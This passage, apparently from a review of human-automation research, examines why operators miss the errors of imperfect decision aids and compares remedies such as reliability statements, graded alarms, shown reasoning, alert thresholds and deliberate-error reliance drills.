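| 10% | Both | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.49 s | 53% | 2% |
| 50% | No support | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.70 s | 22% | 19% |
| 50% | Line | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.68 s | 19% | 22% |
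| 50% | Aid | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 s | 19% | 16% |
| 50% | Both | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.77 s | 15% | 17% |

The share of long bars had little or no effect on sensitivity, but it shifted the criterion a lot. Students who seldom saw long bars wanted much more evidence before they rejected one, and none of the displays reliably reduced this bias. The shift was probably larger than the table suggests. Applying the usual formula to the average numbers of misses and false alarms gives a criterion of about 1.2 without support, not 0.5. A criterion of 1.2 is close to ideal for someone who regards both errors as equally bad.

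Support improved sensitivity somewhat, but only the line and aid together were clearly better than no support. The aid also made students slower. Kneeland and colleagues measured efficiency by combining speed and accuracy, and students were no more efficient with the aid than without it, and sometimes less. How well they did with each display also depended on which one they saw first.

Students answered much faster when long bars were rare. When nine bars in ten are short, people can prepare the answer "short" in advance, and they could presumably do the same with "long" if nine in ten were long. The difference in speed is therefore not evidence that threats take longer to handle.

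This speed complicates the comparison, since the aid may have seemed less useful in the 10% group partly because students did not wait for it. The aid's colour appeared after a random delay that averaged 0.68 seconds, and students in the 10% group took about half a second to answer. They must have answered before the colour appeared on roughly half of the trials, while students in the 50% group did so on about a third. This may help explain why students with the aid still missed 55% of the rare long bars, although they would have missed only about 5% if they had copied it.

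Difficulty had almost no effect on sensitivity, criterion or speed. This is surprising, because the extra overlap between the bars halved the highest d′ possible without the aid, from 4 to 2. Students working without the aid were close to that limit in the difficult version but far below it in the easy one, perhaps because haste or a poor memory for the bars' lengths held them back in both. Since the difficult version was no harder for them, the experiment cannot show how difficulty and the share of targets combine.

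The paper also doesn't report how often students rejected the aid's wrong recommendations. Kneeland and colleagues found that the aid's colour helped predict a student's answer even after controlling for the bar's true category, so students were using the aid. But they could have been following its correct advice as well as its wrong advice. Each student judged 800 bars with an aid that was wrong 5% of the time, so each saw about 40 errors, for a total of more than 2,000 across the experiment. The data are public, so anyone could separate these trials and test at least the effect of the threat share.

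Even then, it would be hard to draw conclusions about threats. A long bar was not dangerous, and rejecting it took one click, the same as accepting a short bar. The evidence was always in view, the student had no other task to attend to, and the next bar did not appear until the student had answered. The first three premises therefore did not apply. The experiment measures how rarity affects judgement, but it provides very little evidence about an operator who is running out of time.

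### Extra work at different threat shares

Manzey and colleagues' chemical-plant experiments come closer to testing the claim, because they varied the share of faulty containers and also made checks longer or added a third task. The researchers expected both longer checks and a third task to make people check less, ignore more alerts when most were false, and accept more when most were true, but only the third task clearly had these effects.

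More work made people worse at rejecting false alerts when the share of faulty containers was higher but not when it was lower, as the combined claim predicts. When about 5% of containers were faulty and 90% of alerts were false, the busier participants mostly ignored alerts that the less busy ones checked. Ignoring a false alert is the right decision, so the extra work did little harm to the rejection of false alerts. When about 54% of containers were faulty and 70% of alerts were true, the busier participants mostly accepted alerts that the less busy ones checked, and so accepted false ones too.

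At the highest threat share, about 82%, participants mostly accepted alerts whether they had two tasks or three, so the third task could do little to worsen their detection of false alerts. This pattern is based on the most common response in each group and on a comparison between small, separate experiments. It is still probably the best evidence for the claim, although it covers only false alerts and comes from students sorting containers.

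### Simulations of military work

No published experiment using an air-defence, drone-control, naval or cyber-defence simulation seems to have deliberately varied the ratio of threats to non-threats while operators used an imperfect aid. Several similar experiments varied something else.

In *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation* (Lin, 2017), operators controlled several simulated drones with automated help on two surveillance tasks. Lin varied the level of automation and raised the demands on operators by adding events to their other tasks, but did not vary the share of threats. The dissertation measures neglected tasks separately from reliance on the automation, which is useful for testing the fourth premise. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people searched sonar images for mines with an aid that raised many false alarms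 in one block and few in another. This changed how trustworthy an alert was, but not how common mines were. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* also used sonar images, but varied how tired the operators were.

One reason for the gap may be that researchers treat the threat share as a nuisance variable to control. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, half of the images contained a gun or a knife. The paper justifies the fixed ratio by arguing that changing it would affect people's response bias but not their ability to detect targets. That is reasonable for a study of detection, but a change in bias is enough to change which of the aid's errors an operator rejects, as the ideal operator's catch rates show. Complexity has also received too little attention, according to *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (2023), which considers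 its role in decisions that people make with AI.

### Separating the share from the number of threats

If an experiment only raised the threat share and people caught fewer errors, it could not show whether they had changed their criterion or just had more threats to deal with, because a higher share usually also means more threats per minute. For example, Manzey and colleagues kept the flow at about six containers a minute, so faulty ones arrived about once every three minutes at the lowest share and about five times a minute at the highest.

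Studies can also confound the two factors by lowering the threat share as the task becomes more complex. In *The Influence of Set Size in a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2024) had participants steer a ship among three, six or nine other vessels, exactly one of which was hostile. As the number of vessels rose, the share that were hostile fell from 33% to 17% and then to 11%. Crowding and rarity could both make the hostile vessel harder to find, and this design does not separate their effects.

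Experimenters cannot hold both the event rate and the number of threats per minute constant while they change the share of threats. But they can keep the time operators have left for checks constant by changing how long each batch of contacts lasts. With 20 contacts per batch and the handling times from the example, the batches would last as follows.

| Threat share | Long enough for 24 s of checks | Long enough for 8 s of checks |
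|---|---|---|
| 20% (4 threats) | 60 s | 44 s |
| 40% (8 threats) | 76 s | 60 s |

Comparing rows within a column shows the effect of the threat share when operators have equal time for checks. Comparing columns within a row shows the effect of time pressure at a constant share. The usual experiment raises the share without changing the time limit, so it compares the top left cell with the bottom right and mixes the two effects.

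The experimenters would first have to measure how long participants take to handle each kind of contact. They could then run every cell with both quick and slow checks to add complexity. The aid should detect the same proportion of threats and wrongly flag the same proportion of non-threats throughout. Its mix of errors will still change with the share of threats, so the experimenters should report the catch rates for false alerts and wrong all-clears separately. A group without an aid would show how much of any change comes from the ordinary prevalence effect.

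If the four premises were the whole explanation, operators who had 24 seconds for four-second checks and checked at random would catch 0.6 errors per batch, whether the threat share was 20% or 40%. Operators who checked alerts first would, in the same time, catch 1.7 errors at a 20% share but only 0.8 at 40%.

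## What helps operators catch more of the aid's errors

The remedy depends on why operators miss errors. An organisation can correct their beliefs about the aid, change how readily they call something a threat, make checks easier, adjust the aid or give them practice at noticing its mistakes. If operators have too much to do, the organisation can choose which cases they see, as Kaza and colleagues' referral rule does.

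Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a remedy has worked, because it can rise without operators catching any more errors. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time, and operators accept 85% of its right recommendations and reject 70% of its wrong ones. They make the right decision 82% of the time. If a new display leads them to accept 95% of the right recommendations, their accuracy rises to 90%, but they still miss 30% of the aid's errors.

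### Stating how reliable the aid is

Operators who misjudge how much a recommendation is worth might do better if someone told them. Du, Huang and Yang (2019, *Not all information is equal*) compared three ways of telling them. Sixty students steered simulated drones while looking for people in photographs, much the same task as Schuler and Yang's. A threat appeared on about 30% of trials. Each student did 50 trials with a poor detector and 50 with a better one, and the experimenters told each group something different about the detectors. The figures below are for the poor detector.

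| What students knew about the detector | Alerts accepted without looking | Silences accepted without looking | Correct decisions about threats | Average score, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is right 74% of the time | 32% | 47% | 84% | 10.6 |
| 54% of its alerts and 92% of its silences are correct | 18% | 84% | 86% | 11.0 |
| It detects 87% of threats and stays silent on 69% of non-threats | 33% | 38% | 85% | 9.9 |

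Students who knew the predictive values (the middle row) left far more silences unchecked, which gave them more time to steer. Across both detectors, this group and the students who knew the overall accuracy scored higher than those who knew only the detection rates, but all three groups judged threats about equally well.

Knowing the predictive values therefore helped students use their time better, but probably made them less likely to catch wrong all-clears. Someone who accepts 84% of all-clears without looking can expect to catch at most 16% of the threats the detector misses, compared with up to 62% for someone who accepts 38%. The difference hardly affected accuracy, because the poor detector missed only two threats in 50 trials.

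An operator who cannot tell which of the aid's silences are wrong should check all of them if a check is worthwhile and none if it isn't. Du and colleagues argue that if 92% of silences are correct, operators should check about 8% of them, but this doesn't follow, because those checks would catch only about 8% of the wrong silences. The students who knew only the detection rates were at a disadvantage, because nobody told them the threat share, which they needed to work out the predictive values.

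A stated predictive value is correct for only one threat share. If the share rose from 30% to 60%, the poor detector's silences would be correct about 77% of the time instead of 92%. An air-defence crew that moved to a sector with a higher threat share would need new figures, and someone would have to estimate that share to produce them.

### Grading each recommendation

An average predictive value doesn't show which alerts are more doubtful than others. A likelihood alarm grades each alert by the system's confidence, for example by showing "danger" when confidence is high and "warning" when it is lower. In principle, operators can use these grades to decide which recommendations to check.

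Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared a simple alarm with two messages to a graded one with four. Eighteen graduate students searched simulated subway baggage for items such as knives and guns, and about 30% of the bags contained a forbidden item. Each student used both alarms with an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, with six students at each level. The alarm format made no reliable difference with the 70% and 80% aids. With the 90% aid, students did worse with the graded alarm, where their d′ was 1.87 compared with 2.56 for the aid alone. With the simple alarm, they did about 11% better than the aid.

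This result is strange because the graded alarm gave students more information. The 90% aid showed its two uncertain messages on only 16 of every 100 bags, but those bags accounted for six of its ten errors. With six people in each group, one or two confused students could have produced the difference. The measure also combines bags the aid classified correctly with bags it got wrong, so it does not show whether students rejected more wrong advice.

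Zhou also tried hiding the bags that the aid judged safe. Students with the 90% aid gave this version the highest trust ratings, though most of the differences in ratings could be due to chance. But operators can't catch a wrong all-clear on a bag they never see, so even the 90% aid would let through three of every 30 forbidden items.

A larger experiment directly measured how people responded to wrong advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with an aid that was right 75% of the time. For about half the students, the aid labeled each recommendation "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the experimenters explained meant 90% and 60% confident.

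The confidence labels did not help students catch more of the aid's errors. Students with labels rejected about 72% of the wrong recommendations, and students without labels rejected about 73%. The labels were informative, since 80% of the wrong recommendations were labeled less confident, and they changed which recommendations students doubted. Students rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations labeled less confident and 64% of those labeled more confident. They also rejected a larger share of the right recommendations when the aid was less confident (13% against 9%).

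Labels can also lead operators to follow a crude rule. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft showed less automation bias when they knew an aid's current confidence. But many said they always disagreed with low-confidence advice, which meant rejecting it even when it was right.

### Changing the share of threats in feedback

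If operators miss threats because threats are rare, an organisation can make threats more common in the cases that come with feedback. Epping and colleagues tested this in a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for prize money by labelling medical images. The users looked for blasts in images of white blood cells, as Trueblood's students had. A third of the images came with feedback and counted towards the prizes. The experimenters varied only the share of blasts among these images, which was 20% for some groups and 50% for others. Among the images without feedback, the share was 20% for every group.

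When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, people missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts in the other images and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the harmless cells. When blasts made up 50%, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer together.

Some of the improvement may have come from seeing more blasts rather than from the feedback, because adding blasts to a third of the images raised the overall share of blasts from 20% to 30%. This difference may not matter to an organisation that only wants fewer misses.

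The extra false alarms matter more because most images contain no blast. In 1,000 images with 200 blasts, cutting the miss rate by ten percentage points finds 20 more blasts, while raising the false-alarm rate by ten points adds 80 false alarms. If both rates changed by the same amount, the feedback would be worthwhile only if a miss was more than four times as bad as a false alarm. At a 1% threat share, a miss would have to be more than 99 times as bad.

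Epping and colleagues also found a way to reduce misses without this drawback. Some users estimated the probability that each cell was a blast instead of answering yes or no. The researchers adjusted each person's estimates using the images with known answers, averaged nine people's estimates for each image, and then adjusted the average in the same way. With 20% blasts in the feedback, this method missed about 9% of blasts and had a false-alarm rate of about 3%, whereas combining nine yes-or-no answers missed about 28% of blasts. The improvement came from the second adjustment, without which the averaged estimates missed about 55% of blasts. The method suits image labelling, where nine people can judge the same case, better than air defence.

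None of these users had an automated aid. If the result also holds for operators who have one, feedback with more threats should help them overrule wrong all-clears but also lead them to accept more false alerts. Where threats are already common, operators might need extra harmless cases instead.

### Showing the aid's reasoning

Showing how the aid reached a recommendation should help when the recommendation takes a lot of effort to check. The vehicle experiment tested this too. Students had to choose a vehicle by comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot each one, while allowing for factors such as rain. In half of the missions, a chart showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which factors it had counted. If the aid had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the chart. Students could find a mistake by comparing the chart with the map, without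 repeating the whole calculation.

The results below are for students who saw no confidence labels.

| | Without the chart | With the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |

The chart made students faster and more accurate overall, but they caught no more of the aid's errors. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled six experiments on this task and found the same pattern. Showing the aid's reasoning led people to accept more right advice but not to reject more wrong advice, and made them more inclined to agree with the aid. All six experiments used the same task and came from the same research group, so the pattern may be specific to this task.

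People may not have studied the charts closely enough, or a detailed chart may have made wrong advice look well founded. An experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, which Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe, supports the idea that people who expect no errors see little point in checking the aid's advice, even when checking is easier. Showing the aid's reasoning helped people reject wrong advice when they knew that the aid was less reliable, but not when they knew that it was highly reliable.

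Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested whether people would use the information better if they had asked for it. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, the aid was right 80% of the time. Students had the chart on some missions, went without it on others and could choose on the rest. When they could choose, they asked for it on about 41% of missions, although it appeared at once and there was no penalty for using it. Kunar's volunteers asked for the aid's verdict on about a third of mammograms.

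The choice did not help students reject wrong advice or tell right advice from wrong. In the first experiment, they asked for the chart more often on missions they had rated difficult, but not reliably more often on missions where a mistake would cost them more money. One weakness of leaving the choice to operators is that they are unlikely to ask for an explanation of an error they do not suspect.

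Showing the aid's reasoning also seems to do little for overloaded operators. According to Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, earlier experiments found that it did not offset the harm from severe time pressure or an extra task.

Operators may need more knowledge of their own as well as more information about the aid. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for defects in video games. When the AI misjudged a case, testers using it were right 20.3% of the time, compared with 32.2% for testers without it. Giving testers relevant background knowledge along with the AI's advice raised their accuracy on these cases to 27.4%. This recovered more than half of the loss but was still below the accuracy of testers without the AI.

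### Making the aid recommend freely or sparingly

An organisation can also change which errors the aid makes by adjusting how much evidence it requires before raising an alert. An aid that alerts on weak evidence misses few threats but gives many false alerts, and requiring stronger evidence has the opposite effect.

Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023), in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, had 78 professional annotators draw boxes around faces in 30-second videos so that software could blur the faces. One group worked without AI. A second group started with boxes from a restrained AI, which had marked only the faces it was sure of, and a third started with boxes from a zealous AI, which had also marked many doubtful ones.

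| Group | Average time per video | F1 score of the AI alone | F1 score of the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.05 hours | – | 94.5% |
| Sparing AI | 0.91 hours | 93.4% | 96.9% |
| Free AI | 0.73 hours | 90.9% | 96.8% |

The F1 score combines the share of real faces that have a box with the share of boxes that contain a real face. Annotators with the free AI started from worse material but reached the same overall quality in 20% less time. They also missed fewer faces, which mattered most because a single missed face can reveal someone's identity.

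Xu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in effort needed to correct each kind of error. Annotators could delete a false box from the whole video with two clicks, but to add a missing face they had to draw a box and adjust it over many frames. The free AI's time advantage appeared only in videos with about two or more faces on screen at once, so it helped most when annotators had more to keep track of.

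The two AIs differed in their tracking software as well as their thresholds. The researchers designed the free AI's tracker around the annotators' needs, for example by removing brief detections that were usually wrong, while the sparing AI used a standard tracker. Some of the time saved may therefore have come from the better tracker.

The effects continued when everyone annotated 12 more videos by hand, without the AI. Annotators who had used the sparing AI were slower than the other two groups and missed more faces than those who had used the free one. Xu and colleagues suggest that these annotators had come to see the sparing AI's incomplete work as good enough. If so, an aid that misses many threats could also lower operators' own standards.

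How freely an aid should flag contacts as threats also depends on the threat share, which this study did not vary. Suppose the aid that correctly classifies 90% of threats and 90% of non-threats could be changed to one of two new settings. The free setting detects 97% of threats and wrongly flags 25% of non-threats, while the sparing setting detects 75% of threats and wrongly flags 3% of non-threats. The aid's sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell threats from non-threats, is the same on both. For 1,000 contacts, it would make the following errors.

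| Threat share | Sparing: false alerts | Sparing: wrong all-clears | Free: false alerts | Free: wrong all-clears | Extra false alerts for each wrong all-clear avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 25 | 225 | 3 | 9 |
| 50% | 15 | 125 | 125 | 15 | 1 |
| 80% | 6 | 200 | 50 | 24 | 0.25 |

When threats make up 10% of cases, the free setting is worthwhile only if a wrong all-clear does more than nine times as much harm as a false alert, after allowing for the errors operators would catch. When threats make up 80% of cases, it is worthwhile even if a false alert does up to four times as much harm as a wrong all-clear. An aid should therefore generally alert more freely as threats become more common.

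A false alert takes two clicks to deal with in video annotation, but in air defence it takes time to reject, and accepting it may kill people. Too many false alerts can also make busy operators ignore alerts altogether, as Manzey and colleagues' participants did when only 10% of alerts were correct. Operators using the free setting could then miss threats that the aid had detected.

### Inserting deliberate errors

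Operators who rarely see an aid fail get little practice at noticing its mistakes. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose adding errors to an AI system's advice to test whether people notice them. They compare these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to their staff.

To run a drill, an organisation would first decide what kind of error to insert and assess the risk. For example, an AI that drafts doctors' emails to patients might insert a small medical mistake into one email in a thousand, and the system would stop the doctor from sending that email. After the drill, the organisation would check for harm, explain the exercise to the people involved and help those who had missed the error, starting with a simple warning.

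Hunter and colleagues recommend that military operators who detect and respond to hostile activity have drills only in training, because a deliberate error during real operations could be deadly. A training exercise could include errors of varying severity and last long enough to test sustained attention. But operators may be more alert in an exercise than on an ordinary shift, so passing one does not show that they would catch a real error.

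An organisation also learns little about one person from a single drill. A doctor who catches 80% of errors will fail one drill in five. A person can also fail a drill without relying on the aid too much. For example, an ideal operator with a d′ of 1 would fail nearly every drill on hard contacts if the aid was usually right about such contacts. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. To apply this definition, an organisation needs to know how well the person does on similar cases without the aid.

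Hunter and colleagues propose a trial with at least 150 medical students but give no results from actual drills. One group would answer questions with AI help, a second would also face one or two deliberately wrong answers and receive feedback on them, and a third would have no AI.

The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people experienced automation failures during training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that the aid missed, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had experienced the misses later made fewer omission errors, but they made no fewer commission errors and were just as complacent about the aid's diagnoses. If this small study is right, practice with missed faults does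 not prepare people for false alerts or wrong diagnoses, so drills should include every kind of error that matters.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Drills might still reduce it, but this conclusion is a reason to test them before relying on them.

Inserted errors also change how often operators expect the aid to be wrong. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people make diagrams with an AI whose output contained errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used the AI less. Drills with inserted errors could therefore also make operators reject more of the aid's correct advice.

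The size of this effect should depend on how often the aid fails by itself. Suppose one email in 1,000 is a drill. If the aid makes a real mistake in one email in 100, the drills add one error for every ten real ones. If it makes a real mistake in one email in 10,000, they add ten errors for every real one, and doctors could come to think the aid is much worse than it is.

But drills may work precisely because they change what operators expect. In the earlier example, operators lost 5 points by looking at a second display and gained an average of only 1 point from it when the aid was wrong 1% of the time, so they had no reason to look. If drills raised the error rate above 5%, and operators lost as many points for missing an inserted error as for missing a real one, looking would become worthwhile for them. For the organisation, each look would still take 5 points' worth of time and yield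 only 1 point's worth of real corrections. The drills would therefore be worthwhile only if real errors harm the organisation more than the operators' scores reflect.

Drills can also change how common threats seem. To insert a wrong all-clear, the organisation needs a threat for the aid to miss. If it adds simulated threats, operators see threats more often, which should make them readier to report one. Drills that add false alerts on simulated harmless contacts would make threats seem rarer and alerts less trustworthy. Operators would then probably reject more false alerts, but they could also miss more real threats.
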